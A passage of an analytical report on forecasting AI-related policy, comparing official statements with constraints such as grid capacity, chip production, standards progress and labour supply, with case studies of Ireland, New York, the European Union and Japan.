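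Official statements were again the better guide to the direction of policy. A forecaster who expected the power shortage to turn the government against data centres would have been wrong, because ministers kept the target, refused a pause and changed their methods instead. They had started with growth zones and a capacity goal, and by the autumn of 2026 they were rationing grid connections and promising to move favoured projects up the queue. The shortage was the better guide to that change, since it showed where the government would have to act. Both kinds of evidence were therefore useful for judging the government's commitment.

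The 6-gigawatt goal still has four years to run. NESO expects data centres to use 14.6 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2031 and 23.5 in 2036, when it forecasts 8.7 gigawatts connected. If the ratio of capacity to electricity use is the same in both years, about 5.4 gigawatts would be connected in 2031, counting every data centre in Great Britain and not only those built for AI. Ofgem's 8.2 gigawatts scheduled by 2030 would meet the goal only if most of those projects are real, suit AI and connect on time.

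## Ireland and New York: limits on new data centres

Britain refused to pause data centres when its grid ran short of capacity. Ireland and the state of New York had also tried to attract the industry, but both limited new data centres. In Ireland the pressure came from a grid operator that was running out of capacity, and in New York it came mostly from politicians worried about household electricity bills. Forecasters can see a shortage of power lines coming years ahead, but they may have only months to notice growing anger over bills.

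### Ireland's growing share

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to the national statistics office, the CSO. The table shows the CSO's yearly figures alongside the main changes in policy.

| Year | Data centres' use (gigawatt-hours) | Share of national use | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% | |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 6% | First warning from the grid operator |
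| 2017 | 1,762 | 7% | Warning about Dublin |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% | Government welcomes data centres; first restriction in Dublin |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9% | Planning permission needed before a connection offer |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% | |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% | Effective freeze |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% | Government revises its statement |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% | |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% | |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% | New rule on generation and renewables |

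Data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use over the decade. The CSO has to identify data centres itself, partly by searching for the names of known operators and examining the heaviest electricity users, so its totals may miss some sites.

### How much notice Ireland had

The earliest public warning seems to be the *All-Island Generation Capacity Statement 2016-2025* (2016), a forecast by EirGrid and SONI, which run the high-voltage grids of Ireland and Northern Ireland. In February 2016 Ireland had data centres with about 250 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts) of capacity. Projects totalling another 600 MVA had connection offers or were getting them, and developers were enquiring about 1,100 more. Connecting all 1,700 MVA would have added more than a third to the country's peak demand of about 4,700 megawatts.

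EirGrid and SONI gave a mild warning. In most scenarios they expected Ireland to have enough power stations until 2025, with shortfalls from 2023 only if demand was high or the undersea cable to Britain was unavailable. A year later, they added in their *All-Island Generation Capacity Statement 2017-2026* (2017) that Dublin might need extra generation in the short term because new power lines take so long to build.

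In 2018 ministers were encouraging the data centre industry. *The Role of Data Centres in Ireland's Enterprise Policy*, published that summer by the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation, presented data centres as strategically important investments. In September EirGrid held a forum for the industry, and afterwards it introduced the first restriction. In areas where the grid was short of capacity, which meant Dublin, it could require new data centres to cut their electricity use when instructed. Two months after the forum, a government speech published by the Department of Enterprise still described the steps ministers had taken towards "a strong data centre cluster".

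EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2019) tightened the terms by requiring developers to have planning permission before they could get an offer and limiting each offer to 2 MVA for every 1,000 square metres of approved building. A Dublin data centre could avoid the instructions to cut consumption if it had its own generators, able to run for about 15 hours a day over five days.

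By 2021 EirGrid had agreements for 1,800 megawatts of data centres and applications for another 2,000, against a national peak demand of around 5,500, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. The article also reported a warning of rolling blackouts. On 23 November 2021 the energy regulator, the CRU, told the network companies to offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system.

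The regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but the law firm William Fry calls the result a de facto moratorium. EirGrid was considering just under 30 applications when the rules came out and soon closed most of them, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*.

IDA Ireland, the state agency that recruits foreign investors, tried to soften the policy. Its chief executive contacted his counterpart at EirGrid and came away believing it would judge Dublin applications case by case. But in January 2022 EirGrid repeated that new Dublin data centres would have to wait until 2028, the broadcaster RTÉ reported. The regulator could resist the government's investment agency because it answers to a committee of parliament and not to the minister, according to the parliamentary record Oireachtas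 (2024). Ministers changed their statement only in July 2022, when the Government of Ireland's *New Statement on the Role of Data Centres in Ireland’s Enterprise Strategy* set principles that new projects had to meet.

The warning signs in the data therefore appeared two and a half years before the first restriction and almost six years before the freeze, but they did not show when either would happen. In 2016 a forecaster could reasonably have expected new power stations to be ready in time.

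Data centres kept growing despite the freeze because companies that already had contracts kept building. Data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021. Their average draw in 2025 was under 0.9 gigawatts, less than half of the 2 gigawatts now under contract, so their share of electricity use can keep rising without any new agreements.

### The rule of December 2025

New investment had largely stopped by the time the regulator reopened grid connections to new data centres, according to Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*. Under the new rule, a data centre must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power it requests from the grid. Within six years, it must also match at least 80% of its yearly consumption with additional renewable projects in Ireland. The network companies can still refuse a connection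 if the local grid lacks capacity.

In Dublin, a data centre cannot meet the rule's main condition without worsening an existing problem on the grid. When a cable fails, nearby generators feed a surge of current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. Dublin already has trouble with these surges, and new generators would make them larger. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) describes the region as "fully constrained". It finds room for 150 to 300 megawatts around Galway, Limerick and Cork, probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers are interested in another 6 gigawatts.

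EirGrid could absorb the first 2 gigawatts of data centres because the state had built high-voltage lines into Dublin in the 1970s and 1980s. More lines are coming, but too late for anyone who wants to connect this decade.

*Completely lacking in teeth* (Alexander, 2026) reports that some operators have planned separate sites that run on gas turbines instead of grid power, and that an Irish member of parliament says regulators are now worried about the gas network too. An environmental group has also brought a legal challenge against the new rule over its renewable provisions, according to A&L Goodbody's *Data centres and the grid* (2026).

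### New York's pause

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to halt state permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order with a narrower pause, the first in any American state. It stops certain environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year.

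New York's connection queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres in May 2026, according to the order as reported in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 gigawatts of that joined the queue in 2025.

By contrast, President Trump had ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centres. But his order covered federal permits and land, and New York paused permits that the state issues. A forecaster who expected every American government to follow federal statements would have been wrong about New York. In a federal country, it therefore helps to check first which government issues the permits.

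Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists the order's concerns as reliability, household costs, grid capacity, fresh water and the wider environment. Shortage was therefore one concern, but the pause covers the whole state whether or not the local grid has room, while EirGrid treated Dublin separately from the rest of the country.

The queue is also weak evidence of a shortage, for the same reason as in Britain. After an Ohio utility began requiring large customers to commit money, its list of requests fell from over 30 gigawatts to 13, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). If New York's queue shrank by the same proportion, about 5 gigawatts would remain.

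Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) reports that Hochul plans follow-up legislation in 2027 on tax incentives for the largest data centres and on how to divide the cost of the infrastructure they need.

### From shortage to household bills

Data centres can raise other customers' bills in two ways. They compete for the same electricity, so prices rise if supply does not keep up. Utilities also build lines and substations for them and, unless the regulator objects, recover part of the cost from all customers. If a utility with two million customers spends $600 million on an upgrade for one data centre and spreads the cost evenly among them over 20 years, each pays $15 a year before interest, even if the data centre never opens.

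Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, cites a projection by researchers at four North American universities that data centres will raise average American electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030. Korolov also cites a survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, up from 42% a year earlier, and counts 127 other American jurisdictions with moratoriums.

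Hochul listed utility bills first when she explained her order, writing that data centres threaten "to hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources". *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) reports that she wanted rules to protect electricity customers. New York was also electing a governor that year. Her emphasis on bills roughly fits Papic's argument that the average voter constrains leaders more than anything else does. A forecaster who measured only megawatts would have missed this constraint.

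Higher bills cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same researchers expect the largest increases in Virginia and Texas, and neither state had a statewide pause when New York acted. New York has far fewer data centres than Virginia, so it probably loses less tax revenue and fewer jobs by pausing.

### Is there a point at which governments restrict?

No single share of electricity use predicts when governments will restrict data centres. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, when data centres used roughly 7% of its electricity. Ireland restricted them in Dublin when their share was 8% and imposed its freeze at 14%. Virginia had no statewide freeze in 2023, when data centres used about a quarter of its electricity.

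Comparing the queue with peak demand works no better. The New York figure below assumes a peak of about 32 gigawatts.

| Place | Data centres waiting, as a share of peak demand | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016 | 36% | No restriction until 2018 |
| Ireland, 2021 | 36% | Effective freeze |
| New York, 2026 | About 37% | Pause of up to a year |
| Great Britain, 2026 | 162% | No pause |

The queues are not strictly comparable. For example, the Irish figure for 2016 includes projects that already had offers, while the 2021 figure excludes projects with agreements. Still, no adjustment for such differences would make Britain look under less pressure than New York.

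Spare capacity is a better predictor if the forecaster measures it locally. It explains why Ireland closed Dublin to new data centres and now sees some room for them in the west. It also helps to explain why Virginia differs from Ireland. Virginia belongs to a regional grid that covers all or part of 13 states and can draw on power stations elsewhere, while Ireland's grid has only limited links to its neighbours. But spare capacity is hard to look up. The Irish regulator did not tell the network companies to publish it regularly until December 2025.

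Even a good measure of spare capacity would not be enough to predict the form a restriction will take. ChinaTechNews' *The battle for megawatts* (2026), an investor's case against restrictions, notes that Amsterdam once had a moratorium, while Frankfurt uses zoning to control where data centres go. According to BloombergNEF, Singapore now chooses among projects by how well they serve national objectives, and German grid operators give more weight to how ready a project is. Alexander reports that Denmark has put data centres at the back of the queue. These governments all faced crowded grids, and their choices reflect what each wanted from the industry. BloombergNEF adds that most of the policies are too new to judge whether they speed up connections.

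### Which evidence did better

Irish ministers' statements in 2018 implied that data centres would keep coming, while the grid data implied that Dublin would run out of capacity for them. The statements were the better guide to the direction of policy, since no Irish government turned against the industry and even the regulator thought a moratorium inappropriate. The grid data predicted commitment much better, because the connection rules decided who could build, and those rules followed EirGrid's warnings.

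The constraint data also predicted actual growth well. In 2017 EirGrid and SONI forecast that total Irish electricity demand would grow by between 15% and 36% in ten years, and the CSO's figures show a rise of 30% between 2016 and 2025. Growth continued after the 2021 freeze, as a count of signed contracts would have led a forecaster to expect.

A later forecast has been less accurate so far. EirGrid expected data centres and other large users to take about 29% of Irish demand by 2028, and its *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Consultation Paper* applied that figure to data centres alone. Their share has recently risen by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, it would reach 26% by 2028.

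New York paused permits for new data centres in 2026, although its existing tax incentives and federal statements had both suggested that it would welcome them. The queue indicated about a year ahead that something might change, but not that the state would pause permits. The legislature's vote, 40 days before the order, was the best single piece of evidence, although it suggested a stricter pause than the one that followed. As with American chip exports, a text that politicians had voted on was a better guide to policy than speeches or measurements.

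New York's pause is due to end in July 2027, but it is still uncertain whether it will. By 31 December 2026, state officials must hold a technical conference on connecting data centres, and by 12 February 2027 they must publish proposals. If the pause ends on time, New York will have been much quicker than Ireland, where the freeze lasted four years and Dublin is still closed to new data centres.

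## The European Union: chip targets, AI factories and delayed rules

Ireland can close Dublin to new data centres on its own, but its AI law comes from the European Union. The EU makes law for 27 countries, but its central budget is about 1% of their combined output. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws and runs EU programmes, while national governments and companies hold most of the money. The EU has made promises about chips, computing power and AI rules, so forecasters can compare three kinds of policy from the same institutions.

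### A fifth of the world's chips

In 2021 the Commission set a target for the EU to make 20% of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips, by value, by 2030. In February 2022, after a chip shortage had cut car production, it proposed the Chips Act with this target as the main goal. The act took effect in September 2023. The Commission announced at least €43 billion of mostly public investment and expected companies to match it, for a total of about €86 billion.

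The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, examined the plan in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). It found that the Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the total. National governments and companies controlled most of the rest, and the Commission had no power to coordinate their spending.

The target also had a misleading starting point. The Commission's figure of 10% for the EU's share in 2020 made 20% look like a doubling, but it was the share of revenue that EU-based companies earned across the whole chip industry. The Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres, and in 2020 no factory in the EU could make chips smaller than 22 nanometres.

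The auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%. They cited the Commission's own forecast from July 2024, which put the EU's share of the industry's revenue at 11.7% in 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022, according to EUbusiness.

### Why the auditors could see the shortfall early

A chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one approved in 2025 might not start production until 2030. The auditors could therefore list nearly every plant that might count towards the target. They found 13 existing or possible projects of the innovative type that the Act lets governments subsidise, but the Commission had approved aid for only four. Two of the 13 would have made chips below 5 nanometres, but the chipmaker had put both on hold.

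The EU had also tried this before, with a 2013 strategy that aimed to double the value of European chip production by 2020–2025. Europe's capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but its share of the world total fell because other regions grew faster. The Commission never fully evaluated that strategy, and it skipped the usual impact assessment for the Chips Act because the chip shortage was urgent.

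A forecaster did not have to wait for the audit. In February 2022, the month of the Commission's proposal, the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, estimated that Europe would have to invest about €63 billion by 2030 just to keep an 8% share of production, and €251 billion to reach 20%. If every extra percentage point costs the same, the price is:

(251 − 63) ÷ (20 − 8) ≈ €15.7 billion per point

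The Act's €86 billion would then pay for a share of about 9.5%, made up of the first 8% and about 1.5 points more. This figure is rough, because ASML profits when chipmakers invest more and the calculation leaves out investment outside the Act. It is still close to the 10.5% of world production that Agence Europe's *EU wants to secure its place in global market* reported in June 2026, although the Commission's revenue forecast measures something slightly different.

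No such calculation would have predicted which projects would fail. Intel scrapped a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*. The lost investment was equal to a third of the Act's total. The auditors had warned that a few large companies make most of the investment, so a single cancellation could do serious damage.

The Act did produce results. Science|Business reports that public and private investors have committed €52 billion to factories, and that the EU has set up five pilot lines, where companies can test new production methods. Lotito (2026), in a review for the European Parliament, finds it uncertain whether work on these lines will lead to commercial production.

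In June 2026 the Commission proposed a second Chips Act. Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* reports that the proposal seeks €120 billion and puts more weight on creating demand for European chips, for example through public purchasing. According to Science|Business, it sets no new targets, so forecasters will find it harder to check than the first Act. Chinese executives, by contrast, responded to a missed target by proposing a higher one.

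### What the €200 billion consisted of

In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. "Mobilise" here includes money the EU hopes others will invest. Proto Thema's *The EU aims to mobilize €200 billion in AI investments* (2025) reports that InvestAI accounted for €50 billion, on top of the European AI Champions Initiative. The other €150 billion or so was therefore money that companies and investors had said they would spend.

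Little of the €50 billion was new money either. The Commission planned to take its first contributions from existing programmes, such as the research fund Horizon Europe. Those programmes were part of the seven-year budget that EU leaders agreed in 2020.

The most specific promise was a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) describes a plan for four, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. They would be about four times the size of the EU's AI factories, which are centres attached to public supercomputers. The EU now has 19 AI factories in progress.

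Bidding opened on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites, up from four. Stan (2026) puts the total at roughly €30 billion, a third of it public, and notes that the chips will still come from America (*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The table combines those totals with the tender terms described in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

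| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| National governments, first phase | At least €1 billion | Required, but some budgets unfinished |
| EU budget from 2028 | €4 billion | Depends on a budget the EU has not adopted |
| National governments, second phase | At least €4 billion | Depends on the same budget |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

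The firm EU money is therefore 3% of the gigafactory plan and 0.5% of the €200 billion headline.

Open Future, a think tank that favours open digital resources, points out that even this money will take the form of promises to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than funding for construction. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them. If the equipment cost €4 billion, the EU would buy at most €680 million of computing time. With an equal national share, public customers would cover about a third of the cost, but the companies would have to raise the full €4 billion first and find other customers for the remaining capacity.

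European demand may not be enough to fill the gigafactories, and the tender lets global cloud companies act as large early customers. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, since the EU wants the gigafactories to make it less dependent on those companies. The outcome therefore depends more on private demand than on what Brussels has announced.

### Slow bidding

Companies originally had until 12 November 2026 to bid. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of early offers is only weak evidence of low interest, because companies often submit large bids just before the deadline.

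On 5 November the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, announced a second extension, which moved the deadline for one group of projects to 4 February 2027. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed more time to finish their budgets and commit their share. The deadline for the other group stayed at 3 December.

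Eighteen governments had already signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. One was Ireland, where the grid operator has no room for new data centres around Dublin. Signing cost these governments much less than committing money in their budgets, and the need to commit that money held up the bidding. Britain's Edinburgh supercomputer ran into trouble for the same reason.

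Companies also committed to nothing when they expressed early interest in the gigafactory idea, a response von der Leyen called "overwhelming" in September 2025. The winner of the tender, however, has to finance a site.

EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Agence Europe reports that the sites should start operating within 18 months of the contracts being signed. If the companies sign by mid-2027, the first gigafactory could open around the end of 2028, almost four years after the announcement in Paris.

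### The delayed duties for high-risk AI

The EU needs much less money to regulate AI than to build computers for it. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help the police, to manage risks, control quality and keep detailed records. For systems sold on their own, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

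The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. It moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices now has until 2 August 2028.

In July 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period, but in November the Commission proposed the delay.

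### Four explanations for the delay

The AI Act sets out its duties in general terms and relies on two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail. The law presumes that a company following an approved standard complies with the duties the standard covers. The Commission asked for the standards by 2025, but the two bodies ran late, so companies faced a deadline without an agreed way to meet it.

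The Commission's proposal fits this explanation well. It would have started the duties once the standards or similar help were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the national governments turned those limits into fixed dates. But late standards did not force a delay, because the Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies failed to deliver.

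**Competitiveness.** In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was one reason European companies were falling behind. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment's aims as simplifying the rules, reducing the burden and addressing acknowledged problems with implementing the Act. These concerns help explain why the Commission was willing to reopen a law barely a year old. However, Europe already lagged far behind the United States in private AI investment when it adopted the Act, so the investment gap gave forecasters no reason to expect the EU to change course in 2025.

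In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Airbus, publicly asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act. An amendment later delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months and spared makers of machinery from having to comply with both the Act and the EU's machinery rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is a weak source for a claim about motives, but delays in producing technical standards would not explain a permanent exemption.

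The Trump administration criticised European technology rules throughout 2025 and threatened tariffs over them. Yet the amendment to the AI Act did not postpone the duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, most of whom are American. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises those developers, a larger role in enforcement. American pressure may have made a delay easier to propose, but the EU would probably have made different changes if its main aim had been to satisfy Washington.

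Late standards best explain the length of the delay, but business pressure and worry about competitiveness better explain why the EU chose to delay instead of using its other options. Most of the evidence for these motives is the timing of events, so nobody can say how much each one mattered.

### Could a material measure have predicted it?

Chips and electricity had no bearing on the delay, and money had little. Labour comes closest to explaining it, because standards need experts to write them and national regulators need staff to apply them. The amendment also gave governments another year to set up sandboxes, the schemes in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. The FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) puts the new deadline at August 2027. But a forecaster could not have worked out a date from any public count of AI standards experts or regulators.

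The best measure was a simpler one, progress on the standards. In the summer of 2025, a year before the duties were due to start, CEN and CENELEC had not finished any of them. Anyone could have checked this, and it gave a better warning than Regnier's denial. Like the auditors' list of chip factories, this measure compares the time a job takes with the time left.

The EU had also extended the deadlines in its medical-device rules in 2023, partly because too few approved bodies existed to certify the products. A forecaster who knew that case would have taken the missing AI standards more seriously. But two cases are too few to establish a base rate. The forecaster could tell from the missing standards that the deadline was in trouble, but not whether the EU would postpone it, write its own specifications or let the duties start anyway.

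From November 2025, the Commission's proposal was the best evidence, because it contained both dates that became law eight months later. It did not guarantee the result, since talks between Parliament and the national governments broke down in April 2026 before the two sides reached a deal on 7 May.

### A new ban in the same law

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

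No shortage explains the ban on these apps, which need little computing power, and passing it requires almost no resources from the EU. The Commission's November proposal did not include the ban. Parliament and the national governments added it after an outcry early in 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised images of women and children. A forecaster in the autumn of 2025 could not have predicted the ban from chip counts or the EU's published plans.

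Money and staff may matter more for enforcement, because regulators have to find the people who run these apps, and some will be anonymous or outside the EU.

### How the two kinds of evidence did

| | Chips | Gigafactories | High-risk duties | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What statements implied | 20% of world production by 2030 | Four sites and a €20 billion fund | Duties from August 2026 | Nothing before 2026 |
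| What constraint data implied | About 10% | Few sites without private customers | Nothing from chips, power or money; trouble from late standards | Nothing |
| What happened | 10.5% in 2026, with 11.7% forecast for 2030 | €1 billion of EU money committed, no site chosen | Postponed by 16 months for most systems | In force on time |
| Better on direction | Statements | Statements | Statements | Neither |
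| Better on commitment | Both in part | Constraints | Neither until the November proposal | The draft law |
| Better on delivery | Constraints | Constraints so far | Late standards | The law itself |

Official statements were right about the direction of EU policy on high-risk AI, because the EU kept the duties and still intends to apply them. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause on AI regulation, and the new ban supports that view.

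Constraints predict what the EU builds better than how it regulates. A chip factory that takes five years to build will not open in three, whatever Parliament votes. But legislators can impose a legal duty before anyone is ready for it, or postpone one that companies could have met. A shortage of standards or staff affects regulation only by making legislators more willing to change the law, so a forecaster has to predict their reaction as well as the shortage. Shortages don't have even this indirect effect on a rule that needs almost no preparation, such as the nudification ban.

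The high-risk duties will start in December 2027 unless the EU amends the law again. The new dates no longer depend on the standards, so the duties will apply even if CEN and CENELEC are still late. The number of standards finished by the summer of 2027 should be a better guide to whether the EU will amend the law than any assurance from the Commission.

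## Japan: a shrinking workforce and a permissive AI law

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in 2026. Japan had no similar deadline to postpone, because the AI law its parliament passed in May 2025 has almost no duties for companies and no penalties. Japan is also losing workers quickly, which could explain why the law is so permissive.

Shortages of chips, electricity or money limit a country's use of AI, since it cannot run data centres without them. A shortage of workers such as nurses or drivers can instead push a government towards AI, because the country has a stronger reason to want machines that can do their work. A shortage of AI engineers or regulators, however, limits a country just as a shortage of chips does.

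### Where the workers are missing

Japan had about 87 million people aged 15 to 64 in 1995 and under 74 million in 2024. The government's population institute expects about 62 million in 2040. The fall has been steeper outside the capital, at about a fifth, or some 15 million people, over 30 years, according to the Cabinet Office slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026). The size of the working-age population is the easiest material constraint to forecast, because nearly everyone who will be of working age in 2040 has already been born.

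The Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of a recruitment company, projected in 2023 that Japan would be 11 million workers short by 2040. The table lists the institute's rounded shortage figures for four kinds of work alongside the share of workers in the closest matching industry whose employer had introduced generative AI, allowed it or was testing it. These shares come from a 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, which the government presented to its AI panel in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

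| Work | Projected shortfall in 2040, as a share of workers needed | Generative AI at work, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 8.9% (with medicine and welfare) |
| Transport | 24% | 12.4% |
| Construction | 22% | 17.7% |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 30.5% |

AI use is lowest where the labour shortage is worst. The survey covers only generative AI, which can write a care record but cannot lift a patient or drive a lorry. Even so, the shortage alone has not been enough so far to bring AI into these workplaces.

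Japan's public finances look worse than those of any other large rich country. Gross government debt was well over 200% of GDP when parliament passed the AI law, though the government could still borrow for ten years at about 1.5%. Despite the debt, ministers announced more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support for AI and chips in November 2024. The debt can't explain why the law is light either, because imposing duties on companies costs a government little.

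### The 2025 law

Most of the law consists of instructions to the government. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) requires the state to support research, share computing facilities, train specialists and issue guidelines. A headquarters chaired by the prime minister, which includes every cabinet minister, drafts an AI Basic Plan. Unlike the Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, the law does not tie Japan to one technical approach.

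Under Article 7, companies should try to use AI actively in their business and must cooperate with the government's measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice faces no fine. In *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), the law firm One Asia Lawyers considers Article 7 the only one of the 28 articles that really addresses companies, but warns them not to ignore the official guidelines that fill the gaps.

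The government had leaned the other way a year earlier. In early 2024 it signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By February 2025 its expert panel recommended a light approach in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report, and gave several reasons:

- Existing laws already covered many of the harms. For example, the criminal code applies to someone who makes a computer virus with generative AI.
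- Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hold back more than they need to.
- Officials can update guidelines faster than parliament can amend a statute.
- Even a duty without a penalty has some effect on companies.

The panel wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, but it did not base its case for light rules on the shrinking workforce. The shortage it discussed was of AI specialists, which it proposed to address through training. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, justifies the law by citing Japan's slow progress in AI and public concern about the technology.

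The panel cited a survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. A forecaster who followed Papic and looked first at the average voter might have expected the law to include penalties, although few people choose a party for its AI policy.

Labour shortages matter more in the government's spending plans. The 2026 Cabinet Office slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to about 12 million workers. In July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi named three areas for concentrated public and private investment, including work where AI could make jobs easier and so relieve labour shortages, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), the prime minister's office's record of the meeting.

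### Penalties after all

The law includes a promise to review it. The government adopted its first Basic Plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later because AI was advancing quickly. The draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The second plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, committed the government to keep reviewing the law.

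On 18 November a government working group proposed binding duties for AI providers. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the duties would apply to providers of AI powerful enough to help someone carry out a cyberattack or a terrorist attack, for example with chemical or biological weapons. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and foreign companies would be covered if enough people in Japan used their services. The government could order a provider to act and could punish it for refusing to report or for defying an order, but not simply for having developed a dangerous model.

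The change came partly because the 2025 law had not worked as its drafters hoped. The working group noted that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with government investigations despite their duty to do so under Article 7. Some of the industry also wanted rules. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient, while Google asked it to avoid imposing duties on companies before they release a model.

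The government's AI panel outlined a bill on 27 November, and the government wants to submit it to parliament early, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The working group's proposal left open how capable a model must be to fall under the rules and how large the penalties would be.

Japan still supports AI. The working group opposed regulating its development and use in general, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting it. A week after the panel outlined the bill, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make room for more AI. In June, members of the official council on regulatory reform had argued in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026) that modernising rules for AI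 should also include new and stricter ones where the risk requires them.

The shrinking workforce cannot explain this change. Japan was short of workers in early 2024, when the government leaned towards strong regulation, in 2025, when it passed a law without penalties, and in late 2026, when it proposed to add them.

### Ageing and robots

The best evidence that a shortage of workers encourages automation comes from *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), which compares ageing with the growth in industrial robots per thousand industrial workers across 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. The paper measures ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, because companies buying robots think about the workers they will need later.

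Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In their main estimate, which also allows for income, education and other differences, a country whose ratio rose by an extra 20 percentage points added 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year:

0.73 × 0.20 ≈ 0.15 robots a year, or about 3 over 21 years

The gap in ageing between Germany and the United States explains about half of the gap in their robot adoption.

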